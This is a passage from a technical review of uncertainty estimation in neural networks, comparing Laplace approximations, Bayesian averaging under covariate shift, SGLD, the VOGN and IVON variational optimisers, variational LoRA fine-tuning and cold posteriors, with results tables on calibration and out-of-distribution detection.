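Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace the remaining confidence to the finite number of ReLUs. Beyond the last point where a unit switches on or off, only distance adds to the uncertainty, so the variance of the gap grows only with the square of the distance. They add infinitely many imaginary ReLUs, spaced evenly along each input axis. An input further out activates more of these units, each with its own uncertain slope, so the variance they contribute grows with the cube of the distance and equals $\sigma^2|x|^3/3$ along one axis.

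In the example with a standard deviation of $a$, suppose the extra units add $0.01a^3$ to the variance. At $a=1$ they hardly change the confidence, which stays at 0.84. At $a=100$ they lower it from 0.96 to 0.91, and at $a=10{,}000$ it is 0.58. As $a$ grows, the confidence approaches one half, or $1/K$ with $K$ classes. The extra units have mean zero, so they do not change the predicted class, and developers can add them after training.

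The extension solves the problem of extreme inputs, but it is designed to have almost no effect near the training data. Images of house numbers have ordinary pixel values, so they may get little extra variance. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig therefore suggest also applying the same construction to the network's internal features, where an unfamiliar image may lie further from the training images than in pixel values.

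### Confidence on house numbers and scenes

Ordinary Laplace approximations also lower confidence on photographs. Kristiadi and colleagues applied them to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and measured average confidence over ten trials. The noise images in the table are random pixels multiplied by 2,000.

| Images | Point estimate | Temperature scaling | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all layers (Kronecker-factored) |
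|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.928 | 0.865 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.625 | 0.546 | 0.459 | 0.430 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.745 | 0.669 | 0.574 | 0.476 |
| Scaled-up noise | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.174 | 0.618 |

The all-layer version cut confidence on SVHN house numbers by 0.195 and on scenes by 0.269, more than temperature scaling did. It also lowered confidence on familiar test images by 0.106. The AUROC for SVHN fell only slightly, from 0.958 for the point estimate to 0.948, so averaging mainly lowered confidence overall and did little for detection.

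The prior variance accounts for some of this effect. Kristiadi and colleagues chose it to give a good fit on validation images and high entropy on noise images, because tuning it on familiar images alone would ignore inputs far from them. They fitted the temperature on familiar images only. The comparison therefore favours the Laplace approximation, and it can't show how much of the advantage would remain if both methods were tuned on the same images.

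The last-layer version takes 1.7 seconds to classify the test images, compared with 1.2 for the point estimate and 151 for the all-layer version. However, it is less reliable than the all-layer version. On a network trained on MNIST, it left the confidence on scaled-up noise at 0.999, while the all-layer version lowered it to 0.556. The theorem would allow such a result even for two classes, since it guarantees only a limit below 1.

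### Bayesian averages on corrupted images

HMC was the most accurate method on clean CIFAR-10 images but the least accurate on corrupted ones, where it fell slightly below a single SGD-trained network. On images corrupted to look coarsely pixelated, the Bayesian average classified 44% correctly at the highest corruption strength, compared with 69% for the MAP estimate.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains this with an example from MNIST. Some pixels near the edge are black in every training image. Their value is zero, so the first-layer weights attached to them don't affect the likelihood, and the posterior for those weights is the same as the prior. Each draw from the posterior therefore gives these weights random values, whereas the L2 penalty pushes them to zero in the MAP estimate.

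The two methods behave alike as long as the pixels stay black. Suppose instead that noise gives 100 of these pixels values with a standard deviation of 1, and that the prior variance is 0.01, as in most of the experiments with a Gaussian prior. Each draw of the weights then adds a random input with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 1 \times 0.01} = 1$ to every unit in the first layer, whereas the noise does not affect the MAP estimate's predictions.

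The argument also applies to any linear combination of pixels that stays constant across the training images, and to the small patches that a convolutional layer processes. Izmailov and colleagues tested it by adding noise to MNIST images. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least harmed the Bayesian average but hardly affected the MAP estimate. With noise along the 50 directions in which they vary most, the two were about equally robust.

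This also explains why approximations that need less compute do better. A deep ensemble averages several approximate MAP estimates, and regularised training has removed the random weights along unused directions from each of them. MC-dropout likewise starts from a modified version of ordinary training. A closer match to the true posterior can make a method less robust because it restores those random weights.

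This result concerns accuracy and has milder implications for confidence. Random weights make the draws disagree, which lowers the confidence of the average. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian averages had better mean ECE and log-likelihood than the MAP estimate, but did worse on both measures for two corruptions at full strength. Deep ensembles did much better than either under heavy corruption. Izmailov and colleagues argue that uncertainty does not excuse poor accuracy here, since a person can still easily recognise many of the images.

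Their remedy is a different prior for the first layer, with covariance $\alpha S + \epsilon I$, where $S$ is the covariance of the training images. Directions in which the images don't vary get a prior variance of only $\epsilon$, so the weights along them stay close to zero. With this prior, the Bayesian averages matched deep ensembles on ECE and log-likelihood across the CIFAR-10 corruptions. But the average still did worse than the MAP estimate on images with altered contrast, and the prior did not help when a pattern of ten pixels indicated the class during training but was absent at test time.

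The paper also reports that Adam and Adadelta behave similarly to SGD under these shifts. Regularisation matters more, because a weight attached to a black pixel gets no gradient from the data and, without regularisation, keeps its random starting value under any of these optimisers. Adam with an L2 penalty may even remove such weights faster than SGD does, since the penalty is then their only gradient and Adam scales it up to a normal-sized step.

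### Uncertainty depends on the prior over functions

A more basic objection is that even an exact posterior need not be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, illustrate this with a model that contains only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. Once the training data rule out $h$, the posterior puts all its probability on $g$, and no uncertainty remains about the output for any input, even one nothing like the training data. Bayesian averaging preserves uncertainty on OOD inputs only if the prior includes functions that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere.

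The prior over functions comes from the architecture together with the prior over weights. One prior that works well is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. The kernel states how strongly the values of the function at two inputs are related, and here it depends only on the distance between them:

$$k(x,x') = e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/(2\ell^2)}$$

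With one noise-free training point, the remaining variance at distance $r$ is $1-e^{-r^2/\ell^2}$. This is 0 at the training point, 0.63 at a distance of $\ell$ and 0.98 at $2\ell$, where it is close to its maximum of 1.

A ReLU network has a different prior. If it has no bias terms, multiplying its input by ten multiplies its logits by ten, whatever its weights. Networks sampled from the posterior that agree on an image's logits therefore also agree on the logits of every scaled-up copy. This is consistent with the theorem by Kristiadi and colleagues, which limits how confident the average can become but does not imply that it will be less confident than on the training data.

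D'Angelo and Henning first examined infinitely wide networks, where exact Bayesian inference is possible for regression. With ReLUs, the uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the training data. HMC on networks of ordinary width gave similar patterns, so approximating the posterior is not the only cause of the problem. In a test with pairs of MNIST digits, an infinitely wide ReLU network was more uncertain about one genuine digit than about a picture of clothing. With cosine activations, by contrast, uncertainty on small problems looked much like that of the RBF kernel.

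Choosing a prior that is uncertain everywhere may reduce accuracy. For data with a repeating pattern, a prior over periodic functions gave a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel. The periodic prior generalised better because it extended the pattern beyond the training range, which also made its predictions there confident.

Distance-based uncertainty is also difficult to apply to photographs. D'Angelo and Henning note that the link between the RBF kernel and the distribution of the data probably does not hold when inputs have many dimensions. Kristiadi and colleagues tried replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, which receives the network's features instead of pixels. On the CIFAR-10 network, this reduced confidence to 0.565 on scaled-up noise and 0.506 on SVHN, but confidence on LSUN scenes was 0.779, slightly above the point estimate's 0.745. The features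 of some scenes may have been too similar to those of the training classes.

Despite these objections, averaging can help detect unfamiliar images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) found that, with at most 5,000 training images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, Bayesian detection scores did better than the corresponding scores from a single network. With little data, many different functions fit the training set, so the averaged networks disagree more, and the scores can use that disagreement. But averaging can reduce accuracy when the training set is extremely small. In the MNIST tests by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, HMC classified 53.4% of test images correctly after training on 50 images, compared with 66.4% for the MAP estimate. With 1,000 training images, the two were equally accurate.

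### A Langevin sampler with almost no entropy

A sampling method can also fail to produce the disagreement that the posterior contains. Park, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Sampling-based Bayesian Inference with gradient uncertainty*, trained a five-layer network on MNIST and tested it on notMNIST, a set of letters from A to J in various fonts. They averaged 60 draws for each of three methods:

| Method | Accuracy on MNIST | Mean entropy on notMNIST (nats) |
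|---|---|---|
| SGLD | 95.3% | 0.107 |
| Dropout | 99.4% | 0.665 |
| Their own sampler | 98.1% | 1.355 |

SGLD's average entropy on letters was about 5% of the maximum of 2.30, so its predictions were mostly close to certain even after averaging over weights. A method with a Bayesian derivation therefore doesn't always prevent overconfidence.

It is weaker evidence against averaging over the actual posterior. The decomposition above shows that the mutual information can't exceed the total entropy, so the 60 draws must have agreed almost completely on most images. They may have agreed because they came from a small region that SGLD had not had time to leave. SGLD also made far more mistakes on MNIST than the other methods, which suggests that the sampler was poorly tuned or had not run for long enough. Park and colleagues don't report its step size or the number of steps between draws.

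SGLD behaved very differently in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues. They ran it for 1,000 epochs before keeping any weights and then for 9,000 more, which gave 900 draws. Its predictions on familiar images were slightly less confident than HMC's. This result shows that SGLD does not always produce near-certain averages, although the dataset and network were different and the comparison did not include entropies on OOD images.

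The 1.355 nats for the sampler by Park and colleagues may partly reflect the Gaussian noise it adds to the weights each time it keeps a draw, since more noise can raise entropy on every image, familiar or not. They report the sampler's accuracy on MNIST but not its average entropy there. They also did not test a single network without averaging, so the table does not show how much any of the three methods reduced confidence.

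## Optimisers that learn a distribution over weights

Averaging over weights usually requires extra work, such as running a long sampler, training several networks or computing the curvature of the loss after training. An Adam-like optimiser can avoid much of this work by learning a Gaussian distribution over the weights during training. Adam already keeps a running average for each weight to scale its steps, and a modified version of that average also gives the width of the Gaussian. VOGN, which Osawa and colleagues compared with Adam, works this way. Training with its successor, IVON, takes about as much compute as training with Adam.

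### Where the width of the Gaussian comes from

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $\bar\ell(\theta)$ over $N$ training examples. Variational inference looks for a distribution $q$ over weights that minimises

$$N\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\bigl[\bar\ell(\theta)\bigr] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,p).$$

The first term is the expected loss of weights drawn from $q$. The second measures how far $q$ is from the prior $p$. Near a minimum of the loss, random changes to the weights make the fit worse, so minimising the first term alone would shrink $q$ to a single point. The second term is infinite for a single point, so the best $q$ has some width.

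For one weight, that width has a simple formula. Suppose the average loss has curvature $h$ near its minimum and the prior has variance $1/\delta$. A Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ raises the first term by $Nh\sigma^2/2$, and the second term depends on the width through $\delta\sigma^2/2 - \ln\sigma$. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N(h + \delta/N)}.$$

The Laplace approximation gives the same width. With 50,000 examples, a prior variance of 1 and a curvature of 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.045. With zero curvature it is 1, as under the prior. An optimiser that keeps a running estimate of $h$ for every weight can therefore calculate each weight's variance as well. VOGN and IVON use this formula and treat the weights as independent.

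### VOGN step by step

Let $\mu$ be the vector of mean weights, $s$ the running estimate of the curvature and $\tilde\delta = \delta/N$. With one random draw per step, VOGN does the following:

1. Draw weights $\theta = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of the loss at $\theta$ separately for each of the $M$ examples in the batch.
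3. Average the gradients and their squares: $\hat g = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i g_i$ and $\hat h = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i g_i^2$.
4. Update the running averages: $m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + \hat g + \tilde\delta\mu$ and $s \leftarrow \beta_2 s + (1-\beta_2)\hat h$.
5. Move the mean: $\mu \leftarrow \mu - \alpha\, m/(s+\tilde\delta+\gamma)$.
6. Set the variance: $\sigma^2 = 1/\bigl(N(s+\tilde\delta+\gamma)\bigr)$.

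The term $\tilde\delta\mu$ comes from the prior and pulls the mean towards zero, much like an L2 penalty. The small damping constant $\gamma$ prevents very large steps and very wide Gaussians.

Apart from the random draw, VOGN differs from Adam mainly in that it squares each example's gradient before averaging over the batch, whereas Adam averages first and then squares. If a batch has two examples whose gradients for one weight are $+1$ and $-1$, VOGN gets 1 and Adam gets 0. The two examples push the weight strongly in opposite directions, so the data do constrain it. Using Adam's 0 in the variance formula would leave the weight as uncertain as it was under the prior.

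Larger batches do not remove the problem. If half of all training examples have a gradient of $+1$ and half $-1$, the square of the average gradient in a random batch of $M$ examples is about $1/M$, while the average of the squared gradients is always 1. With a batch of 50, averaging before squaring, as Adam does, would make the estimated curvature 50 times too small and the Gaussian about seven times too wide.

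The order also explains why VOGN has no square root in step 5. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, which gives the exact step to the minimum of a quadratic loss. When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the average of the squared per-example gradients approximates the curvature, so VOGN can divide by it directly. Adam's squared average mainly measures the size of the batch gradient, so Adam needs the square root to put it on the same scale as the gradient.

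Per-example gradients are slow to compute because standard software returns only their average. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, VOGN took 53 seconds per epoch, compared with 12 for Adam. On ImageNet, VOGN took 76 seconds and Adam took 44. OGN, which squares per-example gradients but doesn't sample weights, took 63 seconds on ImageNet, so computing the squares probably accounts for more than half of the extra time.

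VOGN also took more tuning. Osawa and colleagues first tuned OGN until it matched Adam or SGD, then switched to VOGN and tuned the prior and the noise.

### Estimating curvature from the noise

Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, introduced IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), which avoids per-example gradients. It uses the random draw itself to measure curvature:

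$$\hat h = \hat g(\theta)\,\frac{\theta-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

If the loss is quadratic with curvature $h$, the gradient at the drawn weight is $g(\mu) + h(\theta-\mu)$. Multiplying this by $(\theta-\mu)/\sigma^2$ and averaging over many draws removes the first term, because $\theta-\mu$ averages to zero, and turns the second into $h$.

A single estimate of the curvature is very noisy. Suppose the true curvature is 4, the gradient at the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.1. A draw 0.1 above the mean has a gradient of 1.4 and gives an estimate of 14, while a draw 0.1 below has a gradient of 0.6 and gives −6. Only their average equals the true value. IVON therefore averages its estimates over roughly 100,000 steps, using a $\beta_2$ that is usually about 0.99999, compared with 1,000 steps for Adam's default.

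Negative estimates could still push the running average below zero, which would make the variance formula meaningless. IVON prevents this with an extra term:

$$h \leftarrow \beta_2 h + (1-\beta_2)\hat h + \frac{(1-\beta_2)^2(h-\hat h)^2}{2(h+\delta)}$$

In IVON's notation, $\delta$ is the weight decay setting and corresponds to $\tilde\delta$ in VOGN. If $a$ is the old value of $h+\delta$ and $d$ is $(1-\beta_2)(\hat h-h)$, then the new value of $h+\delta$ is $\bigl(a^2+(a+d)^2\bigr)/(2a)$. This is at least $a/2$, so one step can at most halve $h+\delta$ and can never make it negative.

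To compare estimates of curvature, Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with three of them:

| Curvature estimate | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square of the averaged gradient, as in Adam | 88.8% | 0.464 | 0.070 | 363 MB |
| Average of the squared gradients, as in VOGN | 92.4% | 0.226 | 0.008 | 645 MB |
| IVON's estimate | 92.6% | 0.219 | 0.009 | 363 MB |

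Squaring the gradients after averaging them gave an ECE almost nine times that of VOGN's estimate, although all three methods learned a Gaussian and averaged their predictions over it. A variational method can therefore be poorly calibrated if it gets the Gaussian's widths wrong.

IVON needs only one ordinary batch gradient per step. Training the ResNet-20 took 0.38 hours with IVON, AdamW or SGD, and 0.68 hours with VOGN. For GPT-2 language models with 125 million and 355 million parameters, training took about 20% longer with IVON than with AdamW. Shen and colleagues averaged predictions over 64 draws of the weights, so classifying an image took 64 passes through the network.

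### IVON against AdamW and SGD

Test accuracy and ECE on familiar images were:

| Dataset and network | AdamW | SGD | IVON, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.2%, 0.066 | 76.6%, 0.038 | 77.5%, 0.022 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 47.3%, 0.421 | 61.4%, 0.138 | 62.7%, 0.019 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 64.1%, 0.278 | 74.5%, 0.113 | 75.1%, 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.4%, 0.064 | 94.0%, 0.043 | 94.3%, 0.010 |
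| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 90.0%, 0.074 | 91.9%, 0.040 | 92.7%, 0.008 |

AdamW had the highest ECE in every row. Its NLL on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, was 6.82, higher than the $\ln 200 \approx 5.30$ that equal probabilities for all classes would give.

The table is also relevant to whether Adam-trained networks are more overconfident than SGD-trained ones. AdamW had a higher ECE and lower accuracy than SGD in all 13 combinations of image dataset and network that Shen and colleagues tested. However, AdamW had much weaker regularisation in most of these comparisons. On the smaller datasets, every optimiser had a weight decay setting of 0.0002, which the common implementation of AdamW multiplies by the learning rate, here at most 0.002. With that implementation, 200 epochs of decay on CIFAR would have shrunk an otherwise constant weight by only about 4%, compared with at least 86% under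 SGD. Shen and colleagues also tuned the settings only for the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and, with few exceptions, reused them elsewhere.

The ImageNet comparison is fairer because AdamW had its own weight decay of 0.1. AdamW's ECE was still 0.028 higher than SGD's. Osawa and colleagues had found almost no difference on ImageNet, but they used a smaller network and trained for 90 epochs instead of 200. Shen and colleagues note that a larger $\epsilon$ might have brought AdamW closer to SGD.

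The OOD tests used SVHN house numbers and photographs of flowers as inputs to the ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, SGD had an FPR at 95% TPR of 20.7% and an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 17.4% and 0.892 for IVON and 17.2% and 0.893 for VOGN. On flowers, the FPR was 22.1% with SGD and 17.8% with IVON. SWAG, which averages weights collected during SGD training, had AUROCs about equal to IVON's on both sets.

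The entropy histograms are more informative about confidence. On CIFAR-10, IVON's entropies had a peak about as high as SGD's, but on the OOD images they were much more spread out. IVON therefore added uncertainty mainly on the unfamiliar images. Shen and colleagues left AdamW out of the OOD test, so their results can't show whether AdamW would have been more overconfident there than SGD.

SWAG did notably better than IVON on CIFAR-10 images with severe corruption. An ensemble of five SGD-trained networks also beat a single IVON run on clean CIFAR-10 images, with an accuracy of 93.6% and an NLL of 0.198 against IVON's 0.219. Combining five IVON runs gave an accuracy of 94.4% and an NLL of 0.179, but raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.029. Shen and colleagues also found that IVON does not work well with batch normalisation.

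Much of the evidence for VOGN and IVON comes from overlapping groups of researchers, but a competition at NeurIPS 2021 provided an outside check. The organisers scored each method by how closely its predictions matched those of a reference posterior computed on hundreds of specialised processors. An ensemble based on an earlier version of IVON won both tracks.

### Fine-tuning language models

Developers often adapt a language model to a new task with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each large weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a correction of rank 8 has about 65,000 trainable weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Fine-tuning datasets are often small, and the resulting models can be badly overconfident.

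Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, replaced AdamW with IVON in this procedure to learn a Gaussian distribution over $A$ and $B$. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, this raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points and lowered ECE by 4.6 points.

A follow-up by Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, used Llama-3.2 with 3 billion parameters and six sets of multiple-choice or yes/no questions. It included two other Bayesian methods. Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian after training with AdamW, and BLoB learns one during training, but only over $A$. The averages over the six sets were:

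| Method | Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | point estimate | 79.5% | 0.187 | 1.74 |
| IVON | mean weights | 80.8% | 0.133 | 0.80 |
| IVON | average of 10 draws | 80.7% | 0.101 | 0.65 |
| BLoB | mean weights | 80.1% | 0.109 | 0.65 |
| BLoB | average of 10 draws | 78.4% | 0.054 | 0.52 |
| Laplace-LoRA (Kronecker-factored) | linearised model | 79.2% | 0.082 | 0.55 |

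IVON was the most accurate, but BLoB and Laplace-LoRA were better calibrated.

Even with averaging, the IVON-trained model remained overconfident on some tasks. WinoGrande questions have two possible answers, so giving each a probability of one half yields an NLL of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. On the small version of WinoGrande, the AdamW model answered 70.3% of questions correctly but had an NLL of 3.27. IVON lowered this to 1.04, still worse than guessing, while Laplace-LoRA reached 0.60.

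All six people who wrote the follow-up also worked on the original IVON paper. Its tests used familiar kinds of questions, so they don't show how confident these models would be on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data.

### Noise during training and averaging afterwards

A variational optimiser can help by using random weights during training or by averaging predictions over sampled weights at test time. Predicting with the mean weights removes the averaging and leaves only the effect of the training noise.

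For a narrow Gaussian, the expected loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\bigl[\bar\ell(\theta)\bigr] \approx \bar\ell(\mu) + \tfrac12\sum_j \sigma_j^2 h_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the curvature for weight $j$. Training with noise therefore penalises curvature, especially for weights with a wide Gaussian. Shen and colleagues suggest that this preference for flat solutions partly explains IVON's results. It need not lower confidence, though, because very wide logit gaps on the training images also flatten the loss.

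Their results with mean weights vary accordingly. The table gives the ECE on test images:

| Dataset and network | SGD | IVON, mean weights | IVON, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.113 | 0.152 | 0.021 |
| TinyImageNet, PreResNet-110 | 0.176 | 0.053 | 0.049 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-20 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.060 |

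On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the mean weights were worse calibrated than SGD's point estimate, and the entire improvement came from averaging. On TinyImageNet with PreResNet-110, the mean weights alone gave almost all of the improvement. Averaging therefore matters more in some networks, and training noise matters more in others.

Averaging tripled the calibration error (ECE) of the ResNet-20 on TinyImageNet. That network has only 272,000 weights and classified about half of the test images correctly. It was already well calibrated at its mean weights, so averaging probably made it underconfident. In a separate test of a small recurrent network on film reviews, averaging lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 87.7% and raised the NLL from 0.428 to 0.568.

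IVON's mean weights usually gave a large improvement over AdamW. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the ECE was 0.278 with AdamW and 0.152 with the mean weights. AdamW's weak regularisation could account for part of this difference.

In the language-model results, the mean weights accounted for 0.054 of the 0.086 reduction in ECE. Training noise can't explain all of this improvement, because Cong and colleagues also set the 10% of LoRA weights with the largest variance to zero after training, and found that this visibly improved calibration. The mean weights are still useful in practice, since each prediction takes only one pass through the model.

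### Tempering the posterior

Researchers often change the weight on the prior term in the variational objective:

$$N\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\bigl[\bar\ell(\theta)\bigr] + \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,p)$$

This is called tempering, and $\tau$ is the temperature. It is unrelated to temperature scaling, which divides the logits of a trained network. If $q$ can take any form, the best $q$ is proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to the power $1/\tau$. A temperature of 1 gives the usual posterior. Each training example counts $1/\tau$ times, which is more than once in a cold posterior ($\tau<1$) and less than once in a warm one ($\tau>1$).

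Suppose that the data alone would put a weight at 1, with a total curvature of 99, and that the prior has mean 0 and variance 1:

| Temperature | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.908 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.95 |

As the temperature falls, the distribution approaches a point estimate, and as it rises, the distribution approaches the prior.

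Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that a temperature of 1 fails in very wide networks. They studied Gaussians that treat all weights as independent, in networks with one hidden layer whose output is an average over $H$ hidden units. At this temperature, if $H$ grows while the number of training examples $n$ stays fixed, the best Gaussian collapses to the prior and the network ignores the data.

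A rough calculation shows why. Shifting every unit's output weight by a small amount $c$ changes the network's output by an amount proportional to $c$. The fit to the data improves by roughly $nc$, but the prior term grows by $Hc^2/2$, because each of the $H$ units adds $c^2/2$. The best shift is then about $n/H$, which goes to zero as the network gets wider. To keep the terms balanced, Huix and colleagues set the temperature proportional to $n/H$. They caution that the result is no longer the usual Bayesian posterior, since it doesn't narrow as the number of examples grows, and that its uncertainty must be interpreted carefully.

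They then varied the temperature for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, using the older variational method Bayes by Backprop, and plotted entropies for 5,000 test images and 5,000 SVHN images. At a very low temperature, the network was highly confident on CIFAR-10, while its entropies on SVHN were spread out. Raising the temperature increased entropy on both sets, more so on SVHN. At a very high temperature, the weights stayed close to the prior and the network was uncertain on both sets, with entropies concentrated at high values.

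ECE does not reveal this problem. In the same experiments, it was low at both extremes, because a network near the prior has low confidence and low accuracy.

Too much noise had a similar effect on IVON. The starting value for the curvature determines how wide the Gaussian is early in training, and its influence fades slowly because IVON averages the curvature over many steps. When Shen and colleagues tested IVON on CIFAR-10, a starting value of 0.5 gave 92.7% accuracy. A value of 0.001, which makes the initial standard deviation about 20 times larger, gave 9.9% accuracy despite an ECE of only 0.003. The NLL was 2.303, the same as assigning equal probabilities to all ten classes.

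### Why cold posteriors often predict better

Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks sampled from the usual posterior, which has a temperature of 1, made worse predictions than a network trained with SGD, but that sampling at temperatures well below 1 improved the predictions. If the prior and likelihood are right, sampling at temperature 1 should give the best predictions on average, so the result suggests that at least one of them is wrong or that the sampling is inaccurate.

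One possible explanation is a poor prior. Most studies use independent Gaussian priors because they are convenient, and lowering the temperature reduces their influence. Some researchers have therefore proposed priors with correlated weights or heavier tails. It may also be that no setting of the weights describes the data exactly. Grünwald and colleagues showed that tempering can improve on the usual posterior in this case for simpler statistical models, but it is unclear how far their results extend to neural networks.

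Data augmentation is another possible cause of the cold-posterior effect. With random crops and flips, a network sees many versions of each photograph, but the likelihood counts the photograph only once. Osawa and colleagues found that VOGN did worse than expected with augmentation until they multiplied the dataset size $N$ by 10 on CIFAR-10 and by 5 on ImageNet. This is equivalent to using temperatures of 0.1 and 0.2, respectively, with the actual number of photographs. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found little evidence of a cold-posterior effect in their HMC experiments and attributed the effect largely to augmentation.

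The selection of training images may also contribute to the cold posterior effect. If a dataset contains only images whose labels several people agreed on, each label is more reliable than the likelihood implies, and a lower temperature compensates for this. Noci and colleagues found in 2021 that selection, augmentation and a poor prior can each produce the effect, so it may have no single cause.

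The theorem by Huix and colleagues offers an explanation only for variational inference. It concerns the best-fitting Gaussian with independent weights in a wide network, so it can't explain why a low temperature helped Wenzel and colleagues, who sampled from the posterior instead of fitting a Gaussian.

Choosing the temperature by accuracy on familiar images can reduce uncertainty on unfamiliar ones. A colder posterior has narrower distributions over the weights, so networks sampled from it disagree less. In the histograms by Huix and colleagues, lower temperatures coincided with lower entropy on SVHN as well as on CIFAR-10. A comparison between Adam and a variational optimiser therefore depends partly on the temperature, and at a low enough temperature the variational network behaves much like a point estimate.
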